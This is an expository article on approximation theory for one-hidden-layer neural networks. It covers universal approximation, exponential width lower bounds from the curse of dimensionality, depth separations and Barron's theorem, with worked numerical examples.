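# Width lower bounds for two-layer neural networks and the curse of dimensionality

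## Two-layer networks, smooth functions and approximation error

A width lower bound gives a number of neurons below which no network of a certain shape can approximate a certain function to a given accuracy, whatever its weights. The networks considered here have one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of neurons between input and output. Mathematicians have known since 1989 that such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough neurons. How many it needs depends on the function and on the number of inputs, $d$. For some functions the number grows exponentially with $d$, which is an example of the curse of dimensionality. Theorists want to know which functions cause this growth and whether a second hidden layer removes it.

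### The network formula

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function of one variable called the activation function. The most common choice today is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{w} v_i\,\sigma\big(\langle a_i,x\rangle+b_i\big).$$

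Here $x$ is the list of $d$ real inputs and $w$ is the width, the number of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a list of $d$ weights $a_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and $\langle a_i,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum $a_{i1}x_1+\dots+a_{id}x_d$. The output weight $v_i$ sets how much neuron $i$ contributes to the output. The network has $w(d+2)$ adjustable numbers, or 102,000 with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. Some versions also add a constant to the output, but Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, note that a neuron with $a_i=0$ can supply this constant.

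Two neurons can represent the absolute value of the first input, since $|x_1|=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(-x_1)$. Each neuron is zero on one side of the plane $x_1=0$ and increases linearly on the other. Every ReLU neuron has this form, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ determine the position and tilt of its plane.

A neuron's output therefore varies along only one direction. Moving the input at right angles to $a_i$ does not change the output, and with 100 inputs there are 99 independent directions at right angles to $a_i$. Functions of this kind, $x\mapsto g(\langle u,x\rangle)$ with $u$ a vector of length 1, are called ridge functions. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) writes a neuron in this form by setting $u_i=a_i/\|a_i\|$ and $g_i(t)=v_i\,\sigma(\|a_i\|t+b_i)$, where $\|a_i\|$ is the length of $a_i$. (If $a_i=0$, the neuron is a constant.)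 A network of width $w$ is then a sum of $w$ ridge functions, and several of the strongest lower bounds use only this fact. They hold for any sum of $w$ ridge functions of reasonable size, so a better activation function would not avoid them.

The number of directions is the main difficulty, and a remark by Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* shows why. One can construct a peculiar continuous activation function for which a single neuron approximates any continuous function of one variable, on any interval, as closely as one likes. Even with that activation, one must still write a function of $d$ variables as a sum of ridge functions, which they judged to be the harder part.

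Authors count layers differently. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, calls the network above a three-layer network because the inputs count as a layer, and Leshno and colleagues do the same. The convention here is the one in Eldan and Shamir's paper, which counts layers of weights. The network above has depth 2, and a network with two hidden layers has depth 3:

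$$x\mapsto\sum_{i=1}^{w_2}u_i\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{w_1}v_{ij}\,\sigma\big(\langle a_j,x\rangle+b_j\big)+c_i\Big).$$

Its width is the larger of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Eldan and Shamir's depth-3 formula gives each neuron in the second hidden layer a private set of $w$ neurons in the first, so a network that they count as width $w$ may have $w^2$ neurons in its first layer. This makes no difference when comparing polynomial with exponential growth.

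### Universal approximation

Three papers in 1989 proved that depth-2 networks are enough, in principle, to approximate continuous functions. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that depth-2 networks with any continuous activation function that tends to 0 at $-\infty$ and 1 at $+\infty$ can uniformly approximate any continuous function on the unit cube to any accuracy. Funahashi proved a similar theorem for any closed and bounded region. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed activation functions with jumps. The ReLU $\sigma$ is unbounded, so it does not meet these conditions directly, but $\sigma(t)-\sigma(t-1)$ does, because it rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace one of Cybenko's.

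Leshno and colleagues showed that, for a continuous activation function $\sigma$, depth-2 networks can approximate every continuous function on every closed and bounded region if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. The condition is necessary because if $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, then each neuron $\sigma(\langle a,x\rangle+b)$ is a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $k$, and so is any linear combination of neurons, however many there are.

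The other half starts with one input and a smooth $\sigma$. The expression $[\sigma((a+h)x+b)-\sigma(ax+b)]/h$ is a network with two neurons, and as $h$ shrinks it approaches the derivative of $\sigma(ax+b)$ with respect to $a$, which is $x\,\sigma'(ax+b)$. Repeating the step $k$ times and setting $a=0$ gives $x^k$ times the constant $\sigma^{(k)}(b)$. Because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, some $b$ makes that constant nonzero, so networks can approximate every power of $x$ and therefore every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, they can then approximate every continuous function of one variable. The result extends to $d$ inputs because sums of ridge functions can approximate any continuous function of $d$ variables. An activation with a corner, like the ReLU, must first be smoothed by summing slightly shifted copies.

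This argument limits neither the width nor the weights. The two-neuron expression has output weights of size $1/h$, which grow without bound as $h$ shrinks. Hornik and colleagues wrote that their results did not address how many units a given accuracy requires, and they left for later work the problem of how that number grows with the number of inputs. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems "will require astronomical numbers of terms", citing the curse of dimensionality. Funahashi left open whether networks with more layers could reach the same accuracy with fewer units. Most of the later theory of width and depth addresses these two questions.

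The theorem also applies to networks whose depth is fixed and whose width is unrestricted. The condition on the activation changes when the width is bounded and the depth is unrestricted, and *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (2019) proves that polynomial activations can work in that case.

### Measuring smoothness

A bound on width has to specify a limit on how much the target function can vary, because a function that oscillates enough needs a wide network even if it has only one input. Two such limits recur in the literature.

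The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$ in its domain. The distance from the origin, $\|x\|$, has $L=1$ in any dimension, while $\sin(\omega x_1)$ has $L=|\omega|$. On the unit cube, requiring $L=1$ restricts a function less as the dimension $d$ grows, because opposite corners are $\sqrt d$ apart. When $d=100$, a function with $L=1$ can change by 10 between them.

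The other limit is on derivatives. A function has $s$ bounded derivatives if all its partial derivatives up to order $s$ exist, are continuous, and are at most a fixed constant, usually 1, in absolute value. This condition quickly gets stricter as $s$ rises. The third derivative of $\sin(10x_1)$ reaches 1,000, so the function fits the class with $s=3$ only after division by 1,000. The function $|x_1|$ has Lipschitz constant 1 but no derivative at $x_1=0$, so it is outside the class even for $s=1$. The Lipschitz and derivative conditions also scale differently with dimension. If every first partial derivative is at most 1 in absolute value, the Lipschitz constant can still be as large as $\sqrt d$. A third quantity, the Fourier moment, roughly a function's average frequency, matters mainly for the functions that depth-2 networks can approximate with few neurons.

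### Measuring error

The uniform error between $f$ and $N$ is the largest value of $|f(x)-N(x)|$ anywhere on the domain, and it is the error in Cybenko's theorem. The $L_2$ error is an average instead. It depends on a probability distribution $\mu$ for the inputs:

$$\|f-N\|_{L_2(\mu)}=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big(f(x)-N(x)\big)^2}.$$

Its square is the mean squared error. Hornik (1991) showed that universal approximation also holds for this error, under any input distribution, when the activation function is bounded and not constant.

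A function can be far from zero in uniform error but close to it in $L_2$ error. On the interval from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely, a triangular spike of height 1 whose base runs from 0.49985 to 0.50015 has uniform distance 1 from the zero function. Its $L_2$ distance is only 0.01, because the spike covers so little of the interval. In one dimension, a spike of height 1 has to be steep to have such a small $L_2$ distance, and this one has a Lipschitz constant above 6,000. In many dimensions, even a gently sloping function of height 1 can have a small $L_2$ distance. On the unit cube with 20 inputs, the cone that has height 1 at the centre and falls to zero at distance ½ has a Lipschitz constant of only 2. Its $L_2$ distance from the zero function, with inputs spread evenly over the cube, is about 0.00001. The cone is nonzero only inside a ball of radius ½, which fills about one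 part in 40 million of the cube.

The $L_2$ error never exceeds the uniform error, so a lower bound on width for $L_2$ error also holds for uniform error on the same domain. The converse fails because a function that is hard to approximate uniformly may be trivial to approximate on average, as the cone shows.

### The Gaussian measure

$L_2$ error depends on the distribution of the inputs, and the most natural choice on $\mathbb{R}^d$ is the standard Gaussian measure, under which the $d$ inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This measure is unchanged by rotation, so $\langle u,x\rangle$ is a standard normal variable for every unit vector $u$, and the $L_2$ norm of a ridge function $g(\langle u,x\rangle)$ equals the $L_2$ norm of $g$ under the one-dimensional standard Gaussian. The Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under this measure, which makes exact calculation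 possible.

The geometry is less familiar. The squared distance $\|x\|^2=x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$ is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For 100 inputs that is 100 give or take 14. Taking the square root shrinks the spread: the distance itself is close to $\sqrt d$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in every large dimension. A standard tail inequality for sums of squared normal variables puts the squared distance between $d-2\sqrt{5d}$ and $d+2\sqrt{5d}+10$ with probability above 98%, which gives these ranges:

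| Inputs $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | Distance from the origin, for at least 98% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.4 to 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 97.7 to 102.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 997.7 to 1,002.3 |

The window stays about five units wide while the distance grows a hundredfold. The Gaussian density is highest at the origin, but the surface area of a sphere of radius $r$ grows like $r^{d-1}$. The probability density of the distance is therefore proportional to $r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$, which peaks at $r=\sqrt{d-1}$. With 100 inputs, the chance of a point landing within distance 5 of the origin is below one in a million. A network could be badly wrong throughout that ball with little effect on its $L_2$ error, unless the mistakes there were enormous.

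The thin shell matters most for radial functions, which depend on $x$ only through $\|x\|$ and account for many of the hard examples. A radial function with Lipschitz constant $L$ typically varies by only about $0.7L$ over Gaussian inputs, so a constant approximates it well if $L$ is small. A hard radial target therefore has to change a great deal within a shell a few units thick.

### Classes, single functions and depth separations

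Theorems that go by the name "exponential lower bound" can differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest kind of lower bound concerns a whole class of functions, such as all functions on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant 1. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) defines the smallest number of hidden neurons with which a depth-2 network can approximate every function in the class to within a given error, where the weights can depend on the function. A class bound shows that this number is large, so at any smaller width, the class contains a function that no network can approximate to within that error. The proof need not exhibit such a function, which could have no short description and never come up in applications.

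A bound for an explicit function removes that doubt. It gives a formula for each $d$ and a proof that no depth-2 network of less than exponential width approximates the function to within a stated error. A network that always outputs zero has an $L_2$ error equal to the $L_2$ norm of the target, about 0.7 for a rapidly oscillating sine wave, so the bound is informative only if the stated error is smaller than that. The formula may also get steeper as $d$ grows. The target in Bortolotto and colleagues' paper is $\sin(4\pi\sqrt d\,\|x\|^2)$, whose slope at a typical Gaussian input can reach $8\pi d$, or roughly 2,500 for $d=100$, so a bound for that function does not show that functions with Lipschitz constant 1 are hard to approximate.

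A depth separation requires both a lower bound for depth-2 networks and a proof that a depth-3 network of modest width approximates the same function. With only the lower bound, whether for a function class or an explicit function, deeper networks might need just as much width. Eldan and Shamir proved both parts for an approximately radial function under an input distribution that they designed for the purpose. A depth-3 network of width proportional to $d^{19/4}$ computes their function exactly, while every depth-2 network of width up to $ce^{cd}$, with $c$ a positive constant, has mean squared error at least $c$, no matter how large its weights are. Bortolotto and colleagues obtained a separation under the standard Gaussian measure, but their lower bound does not apply to depth-2 networks with exponentially large weights.

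## Why a whole class of smooth functions needs exponential width

One such class contains every function on the $d$-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order $s$ are at most 1 in absolute value. A network that can approximate any function in this class to within uniform error $\varepsilon$, with suitable weights, needs a number of parameters that grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. This exponential dependence on $d$ is the curse of dimensionality. The proof compares the number of clearly different functions in the class with the number of functions a network of a given size can compute.

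### Counting bumps

Cutting each side of the cube into $N$ equal parts gives $N^d$ cells of side $1/N$. We choose a smooth bump that has height 1 at the centre of a cube of side 1 and falls to zero at its faces. Shrinking the bump to fit a cell multiplies its derivatives of order $k$ by $N^k$, so we must lower its height to keep it in the class. A height of $h=cN^{-s}$ is low enough, where $1/c$ is the largest absolute value among the original bump's derivatives up to order $s$.

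Suppose every cell contains one bump, pointing either up or down. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum stays in the class whatever the signs, and there are $2^{N^d}$ ways to choose the signs. Two of these sums with different signs in some cell differ by $2h$ at the centre of that cell. If $\varepsilon<h$, no function lies within $\varepsilon$ of both, so a network that can approximate every sum to within $\varepsilon$ must be able to compute at least $2^{N^d}$ different functions.

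A network that stores each of its $W$ parameters in $b$ bits has at most $2^{bW}$ settings. Therefore $bW\ge N^d$. The finest usable grid has $N$ close to $(c/\varepsilon)^{1/s}$, which gives

$$W\;\gtrsim\;\frac1b\left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/s}.$$

Dividing this by the $d+2$ parameters per neuron gives a bound on the width of a depth-2 network. The argument does not depend on the activation function or the number of layers.

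### What the constants do to the formula

People often quote the rate without $b$ and $c$. For accuracy 0.1 and $s=2$, this simplified rate gives $10^5$ parameters with 10 inputs and $10^{50}$ with 100 inputs. The curse seems to vanish if the smoothness grows with the dimension, since $s=d/2$ gives 100 parameters for every $d$ and $s=d$ gives 10.

None of these numbers holds once the constants are included. For $s=2$, a bump of height 1 on an interval of length 1 that meets zero smoothly at both ends must have a second derivative of at least 16 somewhere. A product of $d$ such bumps has second derivatives no larger than this, so $c$ is about $1/16$ in every dimension. A single bump that fills the whole cube is then only 0.0625 high. A network that outputs zero everywhere already approximates it to accuracy 0.1, so the bump argument gives no lower bound at that accuracy.

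| Accuracy | Cells per side | $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, $d=10$ | Bumps, $d=10$ | $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, $d=100$ | Bumps, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | $10^5$ | none | $10^{50}$ | none |
| 0.01 | 2 | $10^{10}$ | 1,024 | $10^{100}$ | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| 0.001 | 7 | $10^{15}$ | $2.8\times10^8$ | $10^{150}$ | $3.2\times10^{84}$ |

Even the bound in the bottom row requires about 8.8 million parameters, or 735,000 neurons in one hidden layer, for a network with 10 inputs and 32-bit parameters.

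High smoothness makes the constant far worse. By Taylor's theorem, a bump that rises to height 1 within distance ½ of where it vanishes must have a derivative of order $s$ as large as $2^s s!$. For $s=10$ that is 3.7 billion, so keeping the derivative below 1 forces the bumps to be less than $3\times10^{-10}$ high.

The constants in upper bounds err in the other direction. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, covered the cube with overlapping patches, approximated the function by a Taylor polynomial on each, and built a ReLU network to add up the pieces. The error estimate includes a factor $2^d d^s/s!$, so the grid must be very fine. For 10 inputs, $s=2$ and accuracy 0.1, the grid has 1,012 steps per side and the construction uses up to about $10^{32}$ subnetworks, while the formula without constants gives $10^5$. With $s=d=10$ and the same accuracy,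 the construction uses up to about $3\times10^{18}$, while the formula gives 10.

The expression $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ describes how the number of parameters needed grows as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks and $d$ stays fixed. Once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, halving it multiplies that number by about $2^{d/s}$. The expression is a poor guide to the number needed at an error of 0.1.

### Weights that vary continuously with the target

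The bit-counting argument requires the parameters to have limited precision. In 1989, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli dropped this requirement and assumed instead that the parameters depend continuously on the target function, so that a small change in the target produces only a small change in the parameters. As Yarotsky quotes it, their theorem gives $W\ge C\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ for some positive constant $C$, however the $W$ real parameters are turned into a function.

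Take the same bumps, and let the one in each cell have any height between $-h$ and $h$, with at least one at $h$ or $-h$. These functions form the surface of a cube in $N^d$ dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from this surface into a space of fewer than $N^d$ dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. So if $W<N^d$ and the weights depend continuously on the function, some $f$ and $-f$ get the same weights. The network's output is then the same for both, and since $|f|$ reaches $h$ at some point, the error there is at least $h$ for one of them.

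Mhaskar (1996) proved the matching upper bound, that about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ neurons suffice for a depth-2 network with a smooth activation function. The proof extends the step in the universal approximation proof that used differences of neurons to approximate powers of $x$. Polynomials of degree $k$ approximate the functions in the class to within a constant times $k^{-s}$. Such a polynomial in $d$ variables has on the order of $k^d$ coefficients, and a similar number of neurons can approximate it. Setting $k^{-s} = \varepsilon$ gives $k^d = \varepsilon^{-d/s}$. The output weights depend linearly on the target function, so the construction satisfies the continuity assumption, and the exponent $d/s$ is exact under that assumption.

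Real networks need not satisfy the continuity assumption, because someone who fits a network to one function has no reason to care what weights a nearby function would get. *Approximating Multivariable Functions by Feedforward Neural Nets* describes results by Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt that the best approximation by a neural network is not a continuous function of the target, so lower bounds for continuous methods do not apply to it. The gain from dropping continuity can be modest. *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) proves that, for Lipschitz functions of one variable and deep ReLU networks of fixed width, discontinuous weight selection reduces the error by at least a factor logarithmic in the size of the network.

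### Sums of arbitrary ridge functions

A bound that assumes neither continuity nor limited precision has to use the structure of the network. Maiorov found one in 1999, in *On best approximation by ridge functions*, for $L_2$ error. Gordon, Maiorov, Meyer and Reisner extended it to uniform error in *On the best approximation by ridge functions in the uniform norm* (2002). Maiorov (2010), in *Best approximation by ridge functions in Lp-spaces*, covered the remaining averages. The best approximation by a sum of $w$ ridge functions, each of any shape, has a worst-case error over the smoothness class of order

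$$w^{-s/(d-1)}.$$

Since a depth-2 network is a sum of ridge functions, its width must grow at least like $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/s}$ for every activation function. The exponent has $d-1$ instead of the earlier $d$ because each neuron now contributes a function of one variable, which can take many parameters to describe.

The proof again compares counts. Maiorov puts signed bumps in about $k^d$ cells and looks only at the part of each function that polynomials of degree up to $k$ can represent. For a ridge function, that part is described by $d$ numbers for the direction and about $k$ coefficients. A sum of $w$ ridge functions therefore has around $w(d+k)$ adjustable numbers, far fewer than $k^d$ when $w$ is a small multiple of $k^{d-1}$. Sums of that size can produce at most $2^{m/4}$ of the $2^m$ sign patterns on $m$ cells, so some pattern disagrees with every achievable one in at least 19%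 of the cells. Because the mistakes cover a fixed share of the region, the bound holds for average error as well as for the largest error.

Maiorov states that the constants may depend on $d$ and $s$, so a factor of $2^{-d^2}$ in front of the rate would be compatible with the theorem. Because the dimension is fixed while the accuracy goes to zero, the theorem does not give the width needed for accuracy 0.1 with 100 inputs. Finding that width requires different methods, and the answer is different under the Gaussian measure.

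Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues (2018), in *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*, used Maiorov's theorem to show that without a smoothness limit, the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly as width grows. With two or more inputs, for any continuous activation function and any sequence of errors that tends to zero, there is a continuous function whose uniform error at width $w$ is above the $w$-th term of the sequence for every $w$.

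### An activation function that stores the answers

Pinkus and Maiorov (1999), in *Lower bounds for approximation by MLP neural networks*, constructed an activation function that rises from 0 to 1 like an ordinary sigmoid and lets a depth-2 network match the ridge-function rate. With the same activation and a second hidden layer, a network can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, and its size depends only on $d$. The proof uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which expresses every continuous function of $d$ variables as sums and compositions of functions of one variable.

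The trick resembles the activation that Leshno and colleagues described. Different stretches of the activation's graph match, up to scaling and a small correction, the functions in a list that includes a close approximation to every continuous one-variable function. A bias selects the stretch to use. The information about the target is stored in the digits of a few weights. In the example with 10 inputs and accuracy 0.001, the network has to distinguish $2^{N^d}$ functions with $N^d\approx2.8\times10^8$, so 1,000 parameters would have to hold an average of about 280,000 bits each.

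Lower bounds therefore need an assumption about precision, continuity or the activation function. With 32-bit weights, the bit-counting argument applies to both Maiorov and Pinkus's activation and the ReLU.

### Average error

A network with a small $L_2$ error may miss many bumps completely, so a proof that checks the network's value at the centre of each cell fails. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova posed the resulting problem in their survey *Neural Network Approximation* (2020). Achour, Foucault and colleagues solved it in *A general approximation lower bound in Lp norm* (2022).

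The argument starts from a packing, a set of functions in the class that are all far apart in average distance. One such set consists of sums of bumps whose sign patterns differ from each other in a fixed fraction of the cells, and its size is still exponential in $N^d$. If a network can approximate every function in the packing closely by changing its weights, the approximations must be nearly as far apart as the functions themselves. A 2002 theorem of Mendelson limits how many such well-separated functions a family can contain, in terms of the number of points where its functions can lie above or below chosen thresholds, in any combination, by a fixed margin. For networks with a piecewise-linear activation, $L$ layers and $W$ weights, the $L_2$ error over the smoothness class with inputs uniform on the cube is at least of order $(LW)^{-s/d}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the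 same rate as for uniform error.

Averaging the error does help with other classes. For functions that never decrease when any input increases, Achour and colleagues showed that networks of threshold neurons of any size have a worst-case uniform error of at least ½, because such functions can jump along complicated surfaces. In $L_2$ the same networks can approximate these functions with an error of about $W^{-1/(2(d-1))}$ when there are at least three inputs, though the dimension is still in the exponent.

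### Deep networks under the same count

A deeper ReLU network has the same problem with the bumps. Yarotsky replaced the bit count by the VC dimension, the largest number of points at which a family of functions can produce every pattern of "above the threshold" and "below the threshold". A network that approximates all the bump functions can do this at all $N^d$ cell centres. But a ReLU network with $W$ weights has a VC dimension of at most a constant times $W^2$, at any depth and with unlimited precision. Hence

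$$W\ge C\,\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}.$$

If the depth grows no faster than a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the VC dimension is much smaller and the exponent is again $d/s$, up to logarithmic factors.

Very deep networks can reach the better exponent. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) proved that a network of constant width $2d+10$ and depth proportional to $W$ approximates Lipschitz functions with error of order $W^{-2/d}$, compared with $W^{-1/d}$ for networks of fixed depth. The construction first interpolates the function on a coarse grid. In each cell, it then encodes the shape of the remaining error in the digits of a single weight, which the deep part of the network decodes. The weights must depend discontinuously on the target function. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019) extends the result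 to every degree of smoothness $s$, with $2s/d$ as the limit on the exponent.

With 100 inputs and Lipschitz functions, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by about $2^{100}$ at fixed depth and by about $2^{50}$ with the best deep network. The second factor is still enormous, and achieving it requires weights whose precision grows as the error shrinks. With 32-bit weights, the original bound $bW\ge N^d$ holds at every depth. The curse of dimensionality for a whole smoothness class is therefore not an argument for deep networks.

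Depth helps ReLU networks approximate very smooth functions more accurately. Along a line, a depth-2 ReLU network of width $w$ has at most $w+1$ straight pieces, so its uniform error on $x^2$ over $[0,1]$ is at least $1/(8(w+1)^2)$. An error of one millionth therefore requires at least 353 neurons. Yarotsky gets the same accuracy by composing a three-neuron sawtooth with itself nine times and adding up the results. The advantage of depth grows as the error shrinks, and it has nothing to do with the dimension, since it appears even with a single input.

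### Infinitely smooth functions

Functions with bounded derivatives of every order can still be hard to approximate in high dimensions, although the exponent $d/s$ alone would suggest otherwise. In *Approximation of Infinitely Differentiable Multivariate Functions Is Intractable*, Novak and Woźniakowski (2009) studied functions on the unit cube whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in absolute value. They showed that any algorithm that learns about the target through $n<2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ measurements, such as its values at points or weighted averages, has a worst-case uniform error of at least 1, which is no better than answering zero without measuring anything.

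The proof pairs up the inputs and sets $t_1=x_1+x_2$, $t_2=x_3+x_4$ and so on, so that each $t_j$ runs from 0 to 2. The functions that are linear in each $t_j$ separately form a space of dimension $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$. The slope of such a function in $t_j$ is the difference between its values at the two ends divided by 2, so it never exceeds the function's largest absolute value. The same bound holds for all mixed derivatives. For any set of fewer than $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ linear measurements, some nonzero function in the space gives zero on all of them. Scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1, this function belongs to the class, and an algorithm that uses only those measurements gives the same output for it and its negative.

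The theorem limits algorithms that use $n$ measurements, but not width, because the best weights for a network may depend on everything about the target. The same functions give a width bound when combined with the counting argument. One can choose the value $+1$ or $-1$ freely at each of the $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ corners of the $t$-cube, and linear interpolation in each $t_j$ extends these values to the rest of the cube without leaving the class. An architecture that can approximate every function in the class with uniform error below 1 must be able to reproduce every choice of signs. With 100 inputs and 32-bit parameters, that takes about $3.5\times10^{13}$ parameters, or 340 billion neurons in one hidden layer. This bound does hold at accuracy 0.1, and for deep networks too.

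The exponential lower bound depends heavily on measuring error uniformly. When inputs are spread evenly over the cube, almost none fall near the corners, where these functions are large. In 100 dimensions, the functions' mean square, averaged over all choices of signs, is $(7/12)^{50}$, or about $2\times10^{-12}$. A network that always outputs zero therefore has a typical $L_2$ error of about one millionth.

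If the corners of the cube are the only inputs, as with yes-or-no data, the difficulty remains even after averaging. In *Model complexities of shallow networks representing highly varying functions*, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2015) studied random functions that assign $+1$ or $-1$ to each point of a finite set. A neuron that outputs only a sign can compute relatively few functions on the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, at most $2^{d^2}$ out of $2^{2^d}$, and a random function is nearly uncorrelated with all of them. For 100 yes-or-no inputs, their bound implies that almost every such function needs output weights whose absolute values add up to more than $10^{12}$. If no output weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, a depth-2 network of these neurons needs more than $10^{12}$ of them to represent the function.

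## Functions that two-layer networks approximate without the curse

The bumps in the counting argument can point up or down independently in every cell of a grid, and networks of modest size cannot match every combination. Many functions are far more constrained. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) gives a condition under which a depth-2 network can reach a given accuracy with a width that does not depend on the number of inputs. The condition limits how fast the target oscillates, averaged over the waves that make it up.

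### Barron's theorem

Fourier analysis writes a function as a superposition of waves,

$$f(x)=\int e^{i\langle\omega,x\rangle}\,\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

The frequency $\omega$ is a list of $d$ numbers. It points in the direction along which the wave varies, and its length $\|\omega\|$ gives the speed of the variation. The Fourier moment

$$C_f=\int\|\omega\|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

adds up the sizes of the waves, each weighted by its frequency. A single wave $\cos\langle\omega,x\rangle$ has $C_f=\|\omega\|$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ never exceeds $C_f$ but can be much smaller, because the slopes of different waves may cancel.

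Barron's theorem concerns inputs in a ball of radius $r$ around the origin, with any probability distribution $\mu$ on that ball, and any bounded activation function that tends to 0 at $-\infty$ and 1 at $+\infty$. For every $n$, there is a depth-2 network $f_n$ with $n$ neurons and an added constant such that

$$\|f-f_n\|_{L_2(\mu)}\le\frac{2rC_f}{\sqrt n}.$$

A width of $(2rC_f/\varepsilon)^2$ is therefore enough for an $L_2$ error of $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this width, whatever the input dimension. In a note added in proof, Barron halved the constant $2rC_f$ to $rC_f$ by shifting the activation so that its values lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$.

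### The sampling proof

The proof represents the target function as an average over infinitely many neurons, then approximates it with a finite sample of them. Barron credits the sampling idea to Maurey.

Because $f$ is real, its waves combine into shifted cosines. If $\theta(\omega)$ is the phase of $\hat f(\omega)$, then

$$f(x)-f(0)=\int\big[\cos(\langle\omega,x\rangle+\theta(\omega))-\cos\theta(\omega)\big]\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

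Now draw $\omega$ at random with probability density $\|\omega\|\,|\hat f(\omega)|/C_f$, which integrates to 1 by the definition of $C_f$. The integral above is then the expected value of

$$g_\omega(x)=\frac{C_f}{\|\omega\|}\big[\cos(\langle\omega,x\rangle+\theta(\omega))-\cos\theta(\omega)\big].$$

Each $g_\omega$ is a ridge function, meaning it depends only on $z=\langle\omega,x\rangle/\|\omega\|$, which ranges from $-r$ to $r$ on the ball. It is zero at $z=0$, and its slope in $z$ never exceeds $C_f$, because dividing by $\|\omega\|$ cancels the factor of $\|\omega\|$ produced by differentiating the wave.

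A function of one variable $z$ that is zero at the origin is a sum of tiny steps, one up or down at each threshold $t$ between the origin and $z$. The absolute heights of these steps add up to at most $2rC_f$. Each step is a neuron that outputs 1 when $z$ is beyond $t$ and 0 otherwise. So $f(x)-f(0)$ is the average, over a random direction and threshold, of a single step neuron multiplied by $+V$ or $-V$, where $V\le 2rC_f$.

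If we draw $n$ of these terms independently, average them and add $f(0)$, the result at every input $x$ has mean $f(x)$ and variance at most $V^2/n$, because each term is at most $V$ in absolute value. Averaging over $x$ shows that the expected mean squared error is at most $(2rC_f)^2/n$. At least one draw must have an error no larger than this expectation, and it gives a network with $n$ step neurons. A steep enough sigmoid can approximate each step. The dimension does not enter the calculation.

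The absolute values of this network's output weights sum to at most $2rC_f$ at every width, whereas the weights in the universal approximation proof grow without bound. The weights inside the neurons must grow to make the sigmoids steep. Barron showed that, for the logistic sigmoid and a ball of radius 1, inner weights of size about $\sqrt n\ln n$ are enough to keep the rate.

The proof shows that a good network exists but gives no practical way to find it. Using a lemma of Jones, Barron showed that adding neurons one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error while the earlier ones stay fixed, still achieves the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Each step requires searching over a direction and a bias, and this search has many local optima. Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds an accurate network for this class in time polynomial in $d$.

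### An example with 100 inputs

The function $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$ on the unit ball has the standard Gaussian density as its Fourier transform. Its Fourier moment is therefore the average length of a standard Gaussian vector, which is at most $\sqrt d$. For $d=100$ that gives $C_f\le 10$, and the theorem guarantees an $L_2$ error of 0.1 with

$$n=\Big(\frac{2\cdot 10}{0.1}\Big)^2=40{,}000$$

neurons. The improved constant reduces this to 10,000, or 20,000 ReLU neurons, since two ReLUs make one sigmoid. With 10,000 inputs the same formula gives a million sigmoids, so the width grows only in proportion to $d$.

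These numbers are upper bounds, and they are loose for this target. The function varies only between 0.61 and 1 on the unit ball, so a constant comes within 0.2 of it everywhere. Because $e^{-s/2}$ is almost linear for $s$ between 0 and 1, a suitable combination $a+b\|x\|^2$ stays within 0.013 of the target. Approximating each $x_j^2$ by a piecewise linear function with 15 pieces then keeps the total error below 0.1 everywhere on the ball and takes about 1,500 ReLU neurons.

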